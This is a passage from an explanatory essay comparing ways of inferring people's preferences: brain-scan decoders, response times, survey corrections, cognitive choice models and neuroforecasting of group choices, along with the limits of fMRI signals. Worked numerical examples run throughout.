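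Michiel Spapé, one of the researchers, argues that social norms may keep people from showing their real preferences online, and that the early brain signals reflect immediate impressions more than considered behaviour. Using these signals could reduce the systematic error caused by social norms, but a first impression can differ from a considered preference. Someone might find a face attractive at first glance and still prefer, on reflection, to see something else in their feed.

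The comparison also needs a strong behavioural baseline. People's views on which faces are attractive overlap considerably, so a system could do fairly well by recommending whatever most people like. To show that brain data improve recommendations for an individual, researchers would have to beat both this rule and ordinary collaborative filtering based on the same people's ratings. The team expected the equipment to take at least ten years to become cheap and convenient enough for casual users.

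### When people gain by misreporting

Brain data could improve a preference model when people have a reason to misreport their preferences, even if the decoder is too weak to give useful estimates on its own. Suppose a town is deciding whether to install street lights and charges each resident £10 more if they report that the lights are worth a lot to them. Street lights are a *public good*, because people benefit from them whether or not they pay. Someone who values them highly can save £10 by claiming not to care and hoping that enough neighbours tell the truth. If everyone does this, the town doesn't install the lights, even though residents would gladly have paid for them.

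Now suppose a decoder can tell from a scan whether a resident's value is high or low, and is right with probability q. The town fines a resident f if the decoder contradicts their report and pays them a bonus b if it agrees. Honest residents break even on average if

q × b = (1 − q) × f

For a resident who lies about having a high value, these probabilities are reversed. If the bonus is set so that honest residents break even on average, lying loses an average of f × (2q − 1) / q. Lying stops being worthwhile once this loss exceeds the £10 it saves. The table shows the fine and bonus at which the loss equals £10.

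| Decoder accuracy | Fine | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | £55 | £45 |
| 60% | £30 | £20 |
| 70% | £17.50 | £7.50 |
| 90% | £11.25 | £1.25 |

With a decoder that is right only 60 per cent of the time, residents would earn more on average by reporting honestly, as long as the fine was above £30 and the bonus matched it. The town would still base its decision on the residents' reports, which are much more informative than the scans. The decoder only has to be slightly better than chance to make those reports more honest, so the mechanism can remove a systematic error that the decoder could not correct directly.

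The method works only if residents can't control their brain responses and researchers have trained the decoder in a setting where people had no reason to lie. It also assumes that people care about their average payment. Someone who reports honestly would still have a 40 per cent chance of a fine, which many residents would consider unfair or too risky.

Another problem is that the decoders in the snack experiment failed for almost half the participants. For a resident whose scans are uninformative, a £30 fine and a £20 bonus cost £5 on average whether they lie or tell the truth, so lying still saves them £10. The mechanism could still work if nobody knew how well the decoder worked on them, because everyone would have to rely on its average accuracy. But residents who took part repeatedly could learn this from their fines.

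## Richer behavioural data without brain measurement

A fair test compares brain scans with the best behavioural method, which can use much more than people's choices. For example, Nora's canteen could time how long she takes to decide between tea and coffee, and survey her on how much she enjoys each. Such data cost very little, and economists have found ways to use them to correct some of the errors in choices.

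### Why choice frequencies are not enough

When a person's choices vary, random utility models define the preferred option as the one whose fluctuating value is higher on average. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from the fact, known to specialists but rarely stated, that choice frequencies cannot be used to identify that option without assumptions about the fluctuations.

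Suppose Nora chooses tea on 60 mornings out of 100, and tea is worth one point more than coffee to her on each of those mornings. If coffee is worth one point more on the other 40, tea is better on average by (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2 points. If coffee is worth three points more on those 40 mornings, her choices are the same, but tea's average advantage is (60 − 120)/100 = −0.6 points, so she prefers coffee on average.

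Researchers usually rule out the second case by assuming that the fluctuations are symmetric around their average, an assumption also built into the standard RLHF formula. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which asymmetry arises naturally. A person chooses between 1 for certain and a one in twenty chance of 20, and their attitude to risk varies from day to day. They take the safe option 60 per cent of the time. But on bold days the lottery is better by up to 2.31 points, while on cautious days it is worse by at most 0.83. On average the lottery is better by about 0.05, so an analyst who assumed symmetry would wrongly conclude that the person prefers the safe option.

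### What response times add

People decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Psychologists have found this many times in laboratory tasks, and *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) cites similar evidence from eBay sellers considering offers and journal editors judging papers. A quick choice of coffee therefore suggests that coffee was much better that morning, information that the frequencies lack.

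The condition that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues derive is simple. Pick any time limit, and count how often Nora chose each drink within it. If tea is at least level with coffee at every possible limit, she prefers tea or is indifferent. If it is also strictly ahead at some limit, she strictly prefers tea. In symbols, the condition is

(1 − p) × F_coffee(t) ≤ p × F_tea(t) for every time t

where p is the share of mornings on which she chooses tea, and F_tea(t) is the share of her tea choices that take no longer than t.

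The table shows three possible records of 100 mornings. Assume that the lead changes only where the table shows a change.

| Record | Tea and coffee choices within 1 second | Within 2 seconds | Within 4 seconds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow coffee choices | 20 and 5 | 45 and 20 | 60 and 40 | She prefers tea |
| Fast coffee choices | 5 and 25 | 30 and 35 | 60 and 40 | None |
| Equal frequencies | 30 and 10 | 45 and 30 | 50 and 50 | She prefers tea |

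In the second record, Nora chooses tea more often, but her quick coffee choices might reflect large differences in value, so the method cannot infer which drink she prefers. In the third, she chooses tea and coffee equally often, so the method infers her preference from response times alone.

The proof depends on a way of writing the average difference in value. It equals the sum, over every size v, of

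(chance that tea is better by more than v) − (chance that coffee is better by more than v)

Larger differences produce faster choices, and each size of difference corresponds to a response time. If tea leads at every time limit, no term in the sum is negative, so the average is not negative either. The researcher does not need to know how many seconds correspond to a difference of one point.

Benkert and colleagues point out that the relationship between value and speed must be the same for both options. If the coffee button were further away, Nora would choose coffee more slowly for a reason unrelated to value. Random delays that affect both drinks equally are less of a problem. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the condition still holds despite such noise when the usual symmetric models are correct. To adjust for people who are generally fast or slow, Benkert and colleagues suggest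 dividing each response time by the time the same person takes to answer a routine question, such as their age.

In the lottery example, the person chooses the safe option more often overall but the lottery in all the fastest decisions, so the condition would not reveal the true preference. The analyst would at least avoid the wrong conclusion. In Clithero's 2018 data on snack choices, slightly more than 60 per cent of the choices that varied between repetitions met the condition. The rest could have failed because of asymmetric fluctuations, or by chance, since a few unusually quick choices could break the condition when each pair is repeated only a few times.

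### Predicting new choices

Response times can also rank options that a person has never compared. If Nora picks tea over water quickly and coffee over water slowly, she probably prefers tea to water by a larger margin than coffee to water, so she should prefer tea to coffee. When her choices vary from morning to morning, and assuming the fluctuations are symmetric, the correct measure of speed is the response time within which she picks the more often chosen drink on half of all mornings. If she picks tea over water on 80 mornings out of 100, this is the time of her fiftieth-fastest tea choice. Tea's advantage over water is larger than its average on half of all mornings, and she picks tea fastest on those mornings, so the fiftieth-fastest choice corresponds to the average advantage.

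On Clithero's snack data, this method correctly predicted 80.7 per cent of choices within pairs that the researchers had not used to work out the ranking. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, then tested it on lotteries in two existing datasets. In the first, 60 people each made 960 choices. In the second, 30 people each made 200 choices while lying in an fMRI scanner, but the predictions used only their choices and response times. The rival methods used four standard models to estimate each person's attitude to risk from the same choices.

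A version of the method that makes stronger assumptions predicts how often someone will choose each option. The last two columns show the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies.

| Data | Correct choices, response times | Correct choices, best standard model | Frequency error, response times | Frequency error, best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks | 80.7% | – | 0.237 | 0.209 |
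| Lotteries, 60 people | 76.1% | 59.6% | 0.212 | 0.135 |
| Lotteries, 30 people | 71.8% | 59.1% | 0.256 | 0.186 |

The response-time method was much better at predicting which lottery people would choose, but in all three datasets a standard model predicted choice frequencies more accurately. This comparison favours the standard models, because a different one was best in each lottery dataset, and each predicted poorly in the other. In the snack dataset, the more accurate model was Clithero's drift-diffusion model, which describes a decision as evidence accumulating gradually until one option reaches a threshold. It also uses response times, but makes more specific assumptions.

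It isn't clear how much of the 13 to 17 point advantage comes from timing. The standard models summarise a person's attitude to risk in a single number, whereas the response-time method can put the lotteries in any order. A simpler method would rank each lottery by how often the person chose it over the reference lottery, without using response times. If that method did almost as well, most of the advantage would come from dropping the single-number summary.

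The response-time method's accuracy of 80.7 per cent is far above the 61.3 per cent that Smith and colleagues achieved for snacks with brain scans. But the two figures come from different people and tasks, and only the response-time method used earlier choices of the same items. Response times are no use for a product the person has never had the chance to choose.

### Removing the effect of a nudge

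Response times can sometimes correct a systematic error as well. Benkert and colleagues consider two ways of presenting a choice, such as two default settings, that push people towards different options. They assume that someone who is indifferent between the options is pushed equally hard in both directions and takes equally long to choose in both cases.

Suppose a company randomly assigns 100 employees to a form on which pension plan A is the default, and another 100 to a form on which plan B is the default. On the first form, 75 people choose A, 60 of them within three seconds. On the second, 55 choose B, 40 of them within three seconds. An employee who is indifferent between the plans takes the same time, t, to accept either default. Employees who prefer A accept default A faster than t, and those who prefer B accept default B faster than t. Together, these two groups should make up the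 whole workforce, so the percentage who accept A within t and the percentage who accept B within t should add up to 100. They do at three seconds, which means that 60 per cent of employees prefer A. The 15 who chose A more slowly would have chosen B without the default.

Benkert and colleagues applied their method to data from an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech (2023), which also included a neutral presentation. Their estimate came very close to the choices people made under that presentation, and was more accurate than those of other published methods. This is a better test than most of the brain studies offer, because the researchers could check the correction against choices free of the bias. But the method only covers biases that researchers can push in both directions, which they can't do with the smoker's addiction.

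Eye-tracking is another cheap source of data, and people often look last at the item they choose. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* examines this link in several food-choice experiments. If people look at a snack because they have already decided to take it, their gaze adds little information about their preferences beyond the choice itself. But if looking at it makes them more likely to take it, gaze data might help researchers separate the effect of attention from that of value.

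### Correcting answers to hypothetical questions

Surveys can cover products nobody has chosen yet, but people tend to say they would buy more than they really do. Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2013), in *Non-Choice Evaluations Predict Behavioral Responses to Changes in Economic Conditions*, treat survey answers as evidence about choices without taking them literally. They collect non-choice evaluations, such as hypothetical choices and ratings, for many decisions and work out how these relate to how often people really choose each option. They then use that relationship to predict unobserved choices.

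Suppose 40, 60 and 80 per cent of customers say they would buy three different snacks, and 20, 30 and 40 per cent actually do. If 50 per cent say they would buy a fourth snack, a shop should expect 25 per cent to buy it. The answers overstate purchases by a factor of two, but they are still useful because that factor is the same for each snack.

The same correction can predict the effect of a price rise that has never happened. If 60 per cent of people say they would buy a snack at £1 and 40 per cent at £1.50, the correction predicts that 30 and 20 per cent will buy it. In a laboratory experiment, Bernheim and colleagues found that their method accurately estimated how sensitive people's choices were to price.

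This calculation could go wrong if people exaggerate more at higher prices, where saying yes in a survey would cost more to honour. Real sales at £1.50 might then be only 12 per cent, and the shop would greatly underestimate the effect of the price rise. *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations* (Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that allows the bias to differ before and after such a change. Under certain conditions, it works even if the change never occurs in the data on real choices. The evidence is still limited, since the paper reuses data from the earlier laboratory experiment and adds one field application.

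The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel worked on both the 2013 survey paper and the brain-scan study of snacks. The two projects follow the same procedure, except that the snack study relates real choices to brain activity and the survey paper relates them to survey answers. So the success of the procedure is not in itself an argument for scanning.

Surveys have a statistical advantage over scans because a researcher with a few ratings per product has to estimate only a few weights, while the snack decoders had far more voxels than choices to learn from. Bernheim and colleagues pursued both approaches to the same problem in parallel, and were already presenting the survey work in 2011 and 2012, before the scan study appeared. Neither paper shows which approach is more accurate for the same people and products.

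### Modelling how people compare options

A third approach still uses ordinary choices as data but improves the model used to interpret them. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studied judgments about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Interviews in an earlier study showed that people often simplify the information. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but ignored how many, and others just counted the features that favoured each patient.

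Their model therefore has two stages. It first converts each feature of a patient, such as the number of dependants, into a score using a rule learned from that participant's choices. It then adds up the scores:

probability of choosing patient 1 = σ(total score of patient 1 − total score of patient 2)

where σ is an S-shaped curve. A standard logistic model has the same form but makes each score proportional to the feature, so that four dependants always count four times as much as one. The new model also allows one feature to change the scoring of another.

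Cousins and colleagues fitted separate models to 15 participants in one study and 40 in another, training on 70 per cent of each person's choices and testing on the rest. They also simulated five decision-makers with known rules.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic model | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 89% | 88% | – |
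| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real participants, the gain in accuracy over the logistic model was at most one percentage point, which is small compared with the variation of about five points. Only the drift-diffusion model used response times, and they gave it no advantage here.

Models with similar accuracy can still give different accounts of what someone cares about. For example, a participant might give one point for having any dependants and half a point for each decade of life gained. Patient A has one child and would gain two decades, which scores 2 points. Patient B has four children and would gain one decade, which scores 1.5, so the participant chooses A. A logistic model that gave 0.4 points per child and the same half point per decade would score A at 1.4 and B at 2.1, and choose B. If such pairs are rare in the test data, this mistake barely affects the model's accuracy,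 but a hospital system that relied on the model would make it every time such a pair came up.

In the two-stage model of one real participant's choices, life gained mattered only when the patient had no dependants. The model predicted 78 per cent of this person's choices, compared with 76 per cent for the logistic model. It is uncertain whether the participant reasoned this way, because the true rules were known only for the simulated people. A practical benefit may be that participants could read the learned rule and object to it. Someone who saw that alcohol use had dominated their choices might decide that it shouldn't. Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand these models well enough to do this.

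The model also assumes that the order of the two patients makes no difference. Order may affect people's choices, however, as it did when the monkeys favoured the second juice. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions describe an ideal decision process, and ask whether a system built on them would match how people decide or an idealised version of it.

### The errors that remain

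These methods reduce random error by making better use of inconsistent choices, and they can remove systematic errors such as exaggeration in surveys or a bias towards the default option. Response times also resolve one kind of under-determination, because they can show which option is better on average when choice frequencies cannot.

Response times don't resolve the more basic ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. The anti-rational coffee-lover would have the same response times as the tea-lover, because response times depend only on the size of the difference in value between the drinks. Habit is a more realistic problem. If Nora takes tea without thinking, her choices will be fast and consistent, and a researcher relying on timing would conclude that she strongly prefers it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that impulsive tendencies can complicate the relationship between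 speed and error.

Richer behavioural data may even increase target error. The smoker probably reaches for his cigarettes quickly, so his response times would suggest that he values them. Bernheim and colleagues' method would use his purchases to estimate how far to discount his questionnaire answer. That is the right correction for a shop forecasting its sales, but the discounted answer may be the best available evidence of his values.

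## Forecasting what large groups choose

A shop deciding how many cigarettes to stock needs to forecast total sales but does not need to know what any one customer values. *Neuroforecasting* uses brain activity in one group of people to forecast the choices of a separate, usually much larger group. In a typical study, about 30 volunteers view a few dozen products while their brains are scanned. The researchers average the volunteers' brain responses to each product and test whether products with higher averages sell better. Each product has only one sales figure, so scanning more people does not add outcomes to forecast.

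### From songs to film projects

Gregory Berns and Sara Moore of Emory University published an early result in 2012. According to Scientific American's *Brain Scans Predict Pop Hits*, they scanned 32 adolescents in 2006 while playing them short song clips from MySpace. Activity in the ventral striatum correlated modestly with the songs' sales over the next three years. Discover's *What makes a song commercially successful* reports that the listeners' ratings did not correlate with sales. It also notes that the sample was only 27 people and that the sales figures included albums and compilations, so a dull song on a popular album could have counted as a success.

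Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, tested the idea with 36 documentary projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays to get projects made. Thirty people had their brains scanned while they saw each project's picture for two seconds and its description for six, then decided whether to fund it. One decision counted for real, and any contribution came out of a $5 allowance. Eighteen of the projects had raised enough money by the end of the funding period. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 32 people and another 36 projects, of which 14 succeeded.

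| Data from the scanned group | Outcomes classified correctly | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Activity in selected brain regions | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Both | 56.5% | 59.3% |

These accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem. An accuracy of 59.1 per cent on 36 outcomes means about 21 correct predictions, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in five. The paper reports p = 0.008, so the test must have counted more than 36 outcomes, presumably by treating different people's responses to the same project as separate evidence. In the replication, 22 of the 36 projects failed, so predicting failure every time would also have been right 61.1 per cent of the time. That comparison would be unfair if the researchers had balanced the two outcomes, but they describe doing so only for individual choices.

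In the main study, a free rule based on each project's picture would have forecast success better than brain activity did. Ten of the 12 projects that showed a face succeeded, compared with six of the 12 that showed text and two of the 12 that showed a place. Predicting success for faces and failure for places, and tossing a coin for text, would have been right 72 per cent of the time on average, though nobody could have been sure of that rule beforehand. A model using activity from the whole brain was right 67 per cent of the time.

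The link between NAcc activity and project success is more convincing, because it remained after the researchers controlled for the type of picture (p = 0.029) and appeared again in the replication. They had fixed the location of the NAcc in advance, but they used the moments at which activity differed between successful and unsuccessful projects, which gave the brain data an advantage.

### Comparing brain activity with laboratory choices

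Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, examined when brain activity forecasts better than behaviour. They reused scans from the crowdfunding research and from an experiment with 32 YouTube videos, and collected new choices online. The crowdfunding scans came from 37 people (32 after exclusions), and 2,956 people online chose between pairs of the same projects. The video scans came from 40 people (33 after exclusions), and 992 people online watched the first 15 seconds of each video and said whether they wanted to continue.

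The researchers also sorted the online participants by how closely they resembled the scanned group in characteristics such as age, education and employment. The table shows the share of variation in online popularity that each model explained. The brain model used activity in the NAcc and the medial prefrontal cortex (MPFC), a region that includes the vmPFC.

| Online group | Laboratory choices | Brain activity | Both |
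|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding, everyone | 0.099 | 0.252 | 0.311 |
| Crowdfunding, most similar quarter | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.356 |
| Crowdfunding, least similar quarter | 0.076 | 0.231 | 0.273 |
| Videos, everyone | 0.005 | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| Videos, most similar quarter | 0.004 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Videos, least similar quarter | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.272 |

In both experiments, the NAcc accounted for the brain model's success. Its standardised coefficients for the full online groups were 0.664 (standard error 0.218) for crowdfunding and 0.512 (0.181) for videos, while the MPFC coefficients did not differ significantly from zero. The video coefficient is about 2.8 times its standard error, which is good evidence of a link, though weaker than the t value of 4.09 in the paper's text would imply.

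The crowdfunding results support the idea that laboratory choices predict well mainly for people similar to the participants. In the most similar quarter, choices predicted about as well as brain activity, and slightly better on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises the brain model for using two predictors instead of one. Combining the two worked best, so each probably contained information the other lacked.

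The videos fit this explanation less well. Laboratory choices explained almost none of the variation in online popularity even in the most similar quarter, so a demographic mismatch can't be the main reason they failed to predict it. In the least similar quarter, the relationship was weak and negative, so videos the scanned group chose were slightly less popular online.

All these figures describe how well a model fits the same 36 projects or 32 videos that the researchers used to estimate it. A forecast for new projects would probably be less accurate, although the brain results are well above the six per cent or so of the variation that two irrelevant predictors would explain by chance. Genevsky and colleagues found that the NAcc result became statistically significant with about 14 scanned people for crowdfunding and 23 for videos, and they suggest that 20 to 25 people may be enough. Their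 calculation varied only the number of people, so it does not show how many projects or videos a researcher would need.

### Shared and individual value

To explain the results, Genevsky and colleagues divide the utility U of option *o* for person *i* into two parts:

U_io = V_ao + V_io

V_ao is the part that people share, and V_io is the part specific to the individual. The division draws on the affect–integration–motivation framework, in which the brain first reacts emotionally to an option, then combines that reaction with memories and circumstances, and then prepares to act. The researchers propose that early NAcc activity mostly reflects the shared part, while MPFC activity and the final choice reflect more of the individual part.

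Suppose Nora's canteen is considering two cakes. The shared value is 5 for walnut cake and 3 for lemon cake. Nora dislikes walnuts, which lowers her value for the walnut cake by 4 points to 1. She has no special feelings about lemon, so her value for the lemon cake stays at 3. If the canteen used a signal containing only the shared part, it would correctly order walnut cake but wrongly predict that Nora prefers it.

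A calculation shows how large this difference could be. Assume that across many products the shared part has a variance of 1 and each person's individual part has a variance of 4, with both normally distributed and independent. In a very large group, the individual parts average out, so a perfect measure of the shared part would forecast the group's average values perfectly. For one person, it would account for only a fifth of the variation in value. Using the formula from the section on individual scans, it would predict

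1/2 + arcsin(√(1/5)) / π ≈ 65 per cent

of that person's choices between two products. The better a signal is at leaving out individual tastes, the less it can reveal about them. A film service could use such a signal to choose films for its home page, but if it used the signal for personal recommendations, everyone would get the same list.

In the 2017 experiment, Genevsky and colleagues predicted each participant's own funding decisions with 86.4 per cent accuracy from ratings of liking, expected success and emotion. Activity in selected brain regions gave 57.8 per cent, and combining it with the ratings gave 85.7 per cent. As in the snack experiment, participants gave the ratings after making their choices, but the gap is very large. The brain data were therefore most useful for forecasting what strangers would choose and added nothing to what participants said about themselves. However,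 NAcc activity did help to predict individual decisions, so it cannot reflect only the shared part.

If the account is right, NAcc responses to a project should be more similar across people than MPFC responses. Genevsky and colleagues report agreement of 0.44 for the NAcc and 0.27 for the MPFC in the crowdfunding experiment, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.41 and 0.20 for the videos. Only the NAcc figures were statistically significant, but that does not establish that they were higher than the MPFC figures. The published statistics also match the formula for the reliability of a group's average response. If that is what they measure, the NAcc responses of any two participants would correlate at only about 0.02. The rest of each person's response could reflect individual value or scanner noise.

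A further difficulty is that averaging removes individual tastes from choices too. With the variances assumed above, the average value in a random group of 32 people would have a variance of 1 from the shared part and 4/32 = 0.125 from the individual parts. Almost 90 per cent of the variation would then be shared, without any brain scans. Laboratory choices would do much worse than this only if the participants had unusual tastes in common, or if a yes-or-no choice were a poor measure of what they value. The first is plausible, because the scanned groups had average ages of about 24 and 25.

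### What larger studies found

In the largest analysis so far, *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2025) pooled the raw data from 16 fMRI studies, covering 572 people and 739 messages such as advertisements and health campaigns. Activity in regions associated with reward and with thinking about other people was related to a message's effectiveness, both for the people in the scanner and for much larger audiences. The brain data also added information beyond the participants' own reports.

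The effect was small. The researchers put it at a Cohen's d of 0.22 for large audiences and said it varied between types of message, in comments published in *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication* (Dolan, 2026). This converts to a correlation of about 0.11, which explains roughly one per cent of the variation. Someone using a signal of that strength to pick the more successful of two messages would be right about 53 per cent of the time. Averaging more people's responses could improve on this if much of the error comes from individual scans.

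These results also complicate the account of shared value, in which the medial prefrontal cortex is supposed to add the individual part. According to Dolan, the extra information about large audiences came from the network for thinking about other people, which includes that region.

Other studies point to different signals. In *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources*, smokers viewed anti-smoking banners in a scanner, and the banners that evoked brain responses more like those of negative emotion got fewer clicks online. Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021), in *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, linked NAcc activity to the direction of stock prices and anterior insula activity to reversals. In their summary of a second, preregistered experiment, they report replicating only the insula result.

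Genevsky and colleagues suggest that different markets may depend on different parts of the decision process, so activity in the insula might predict insurance sales better than activity in the NAcc. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers name the region before they see the outcomes.

In *Neural signals predict information sharing across cultures*, Chan, Scholz and colleagues (2023) tried to predict how often people had shared 96 *New York Times* articles on Facebook. They fixed their prediction models in advance using data from an earlier study, then scanned 94 people at an American and a Dutch university. The participants read summaries of the articles and rated how much they wanted to read each one in full. The table shows each predictor's weight when a model included both.

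| Participants | Weight on ratings | Weight on brain score | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries | 0.248 | 0.273 | 16.0% |
| United States | 0.366 | 0.222 | 20.2% |
| Netherlands | 0.125 | 0.235 | 7.9% |

American participants' ratings predicted sharing better than Dutch participants' ratings did, while the brain scores predicted it about equally well in both groups. Genevsky and colleagues would expect this pattern, since the articles came from an American newspaper. Among the American participants, ratings predicted sharing better than the brain scores did.

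The brain score came from nine regions that the researchers had selected using earlier literature. A second model used 5,137 voxels whose activity had tracked people's interest in reading the articles in the original study. Its score had a coefficient of 0.802 for the original articles and 0.012 for the new ones, so the model barely generalised.

A restaurant study shows how much can depend on the exact choice of region. Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues (2023), in *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, showed 22 people photographs of 78 dishes and obtained a year's sales from the restaurant chain. They tested three locations in the right ventral striatum:

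| How the researchers chose the location | Correlation with sales | p |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to liked and disliked dishes in the same participants | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| An earlier meta-analysis | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| An earlier neuroforecasting study | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The successful location was chosen without using the sales figures, so the result is not circular. But neither of the two locations fixed by earlier work produced a significant correlation. With 78 dishes, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the successful location's correlation of 0.28 runs from about 0.06 to 0.47, and the three correlations are too close together to show that one location predicts sales better than the others.

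Kislov and colleagues report that their full model explained 33 per cent of the variation in sales, compared with 28 per cent without brain data. Much of the 33 per cent came from differences between categories of dish. Without the categories, survey answers alone explained 12 per cent and brain activity alone 8 per cent, while adding brain activity to all the other predictors raised the total from 9 to 17 per cent. The brain data therefore seem to have added useful information, but on their own they did not predict sales better than survey answers.

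The survey answers also explained 69 per cent of the variation in how many participants chose each dish during the scan, while brain activity on its own explained none. As in the crowdfunding experiments, the brain signal was more closely related to what strangers bought than to what the scanned people chose.

### Whether scans beat the best behavioural forecast

Claims that brain activity forecasts a large group's choices better than behaviour are usually based on comparing scans of about 30 people with the same people's choices or ratings. A company could instead spend its scanning budget on asking more people, or people who resemble its customers more closely.

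Suppose the share of the online public that prefers a given film project varies between projects with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A random poll of 32 people from that public would have a sampling error of about nine points for each project, and its results would account for about 56 per cent of the variation in popularity. A poll of 100 would account for about 80 per cent. In the crowdfunding experiment, brain activity accounted for 25 per cent. The ten-point spread is an assumption, but polling would still have a large advantage if the spread were somewhat smaller. Genevsky and colleagues point out that scans look more attractive when the target audience is unknown or refuses to answer questions.

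The questions in these studies also put behaviour at a disadvantage. Chan and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to read an article and then predicted whether people would share it. Many people read about medical symptoms they would not post about on Facebook. In the crowdfunding experiment, people in the scanner decided whether to give up money for a project, while people online only said which of two projects they preferred. None of the studies used corrections like those of Bernheim and colleagues, which use data on past products to estimate how survey answers relate to sales.

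Publication bias is hard to rule out. Journals are more likely to accept successful forecasts than failed ones, and small studies that reach significance tend to overstate their effects. The mega-analysis processes all the data in the same way, which leaves less room for selective analysis. But the team behind it had conducted all 16 experiments, so the mega-analysis can't show how often other teams have tried the method and failed. In the news research, the coefficients for the brain score and ratings both fell to 0.081 in the preregistered study, from 0.135 and 0.186 respectively in the original data.

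### Popularity and preference

Even an accurate forecast of popularity may be weak evidence of preferences. The choices of the 2,956 people who compared film projects online are a good guide to which ones the public found appealing, yet they correlated at only 0.12 with the projects' results on Kickstarter. For the videos, the correlation with real viewing was 0.24. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that differences in the samples, tasks and timing could explain these weak correlations. A real project's success also depends on how much money its creator asks for and how many friends the creator has. Stock prices are even less closely related to preferences, since people buy shares in companies whose products they dislike if they expect the price to rise.

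Treating a sales forecast as a measure of what buyers value would therefore be a target error, just as it was to treat the smoker's purchases as a measure of what the smoker valued. Scanning more people would not correct this error.

Averaging value across people can also give a different answer from counting their choices. Suppose 60 of the canteen's 100 customers like carrot cake one point better than lemon cake, and the other 40 like lemon cake five points better. Carrot cake will outsell lemon cake by 60 slices to 40, but lemon cake is worth (200 − 60)/100 = 1.4 points more on average. A sales forecast based on average value would therefore be wrong even if the measurement were perfect, although average value might be a better guide to which cake would please the customers more overall. To use it that way, researchers would have to know that a brain response of a given size represents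 the same amount of value in everyone.

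## Errors added by measurement and analysis

The meaning of a brain response's size depends partly on the steps between a neuron's firing and the number a researcher reports. Each step can add error, and longer scans reduce only some of these errors.

| Step in an fMRI study | What can go wrong | Does more scanning help? |
|---|---|---|
| Active neurons change the blood supply | The signal can rise while the tissue uses less oxygen, or fall while it uses more | No |
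| The scanner averages over many cells | Cells with opposite responses cancel out | No |
| The person moves | Movement distorts the images | Partly |
| Researchers clean the data and fit a model | Reasonable choices give different results | No |
| A decoder turns activity into a value | It learns from too few examples, or from activity unrelated to value | Partly |

### Blood flow as a substitute for firing

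Active neurons use more oxygen, but the blood supply usually increases by more than they need. The blood in the region then contains less deoxygenated haemoglobin, so the fMRI signal rises. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* notes that researchers widely accept this account of rising signals but still disagree about what causes falling signals.

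Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, tested the account by measuring blood flow and oxygen use in the same session as ordinary fMRI. Forty people did mental arithmetic and an easier control task. Where arithmetic raised the fMRI signal, blood flow increased by 6.5 per cent on average and oxygen use by 3.1 per cent. The fraction of oxygen that tissue extracts from the blood is proportional to oxygen use divided by blood flow, so it changed by a factor of

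1.031 / 1.065 = 0.968

This is a fall of about 3 per cent, which raises the signal. If blood flow had increased by only 1 per cent, the factor would have been 1.031 / 1.01 = 1.021. Ignoring changes in blood volume, the signal would have fallen, even though the neurons were using the same amount of extra oxygen.

Epp and colleagues found that oxygen use seemed to move in the opposite direction to the signal in about 40 per cent of the voxels where the signal changed significantly. The figure was 31 per cent for rising signals and 66 per cent for falling ones. In a smaller replication with ten people, it was 40 per cent for both.

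The reversals were especially common in the default mode network, a set of regions that are most active at rest. This network includes the medial prefrontal cortex, where researchers often look for value signals. Some participants also recalled events from their own lives, which raised the signal in part of the network, whereas arithmetic lowered it. In the voxels that showed both responses, oxygen use rose during both tasks, by 3.5 per cent during recall and 1.7 per cent during arithmetic. A researcher with only the ordinary scans would have concluded that these voxels became less active during arithmetic.

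The percentages may overstate the number of real reversals. Where the signal fell, the average change in oxygen use was close to zero, and noise will make about half of all unchanged voxels look like reversals. But when Epp and colleagues kept only voxels with clear changes in blood flow or oxygen use, they found reversals in 68 to 78 per cent of voxels with falling signals and 11 to 29 per cent of those with rising signals.

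A study of glucose, the brain's main fuel, supports the same conclusion. Blazey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Task-evoked deactivations*, scanned 22 older adults at rest, during a simple visual task and while they completed words. Glucose use generally rose where the fMRI signal rose, but it stayed the same or increased where the signal fell. *High-temporal resolution functional PET/MRI* is more favourable to fMRI. It reports that the fMRI signal and glucose use become more closely linked during tasks, and that people with a closer link over time did a memory task faster. The fMRI signal therefore seems to be a fairly good guide to increases in brain activity but a poor guide to decreases.

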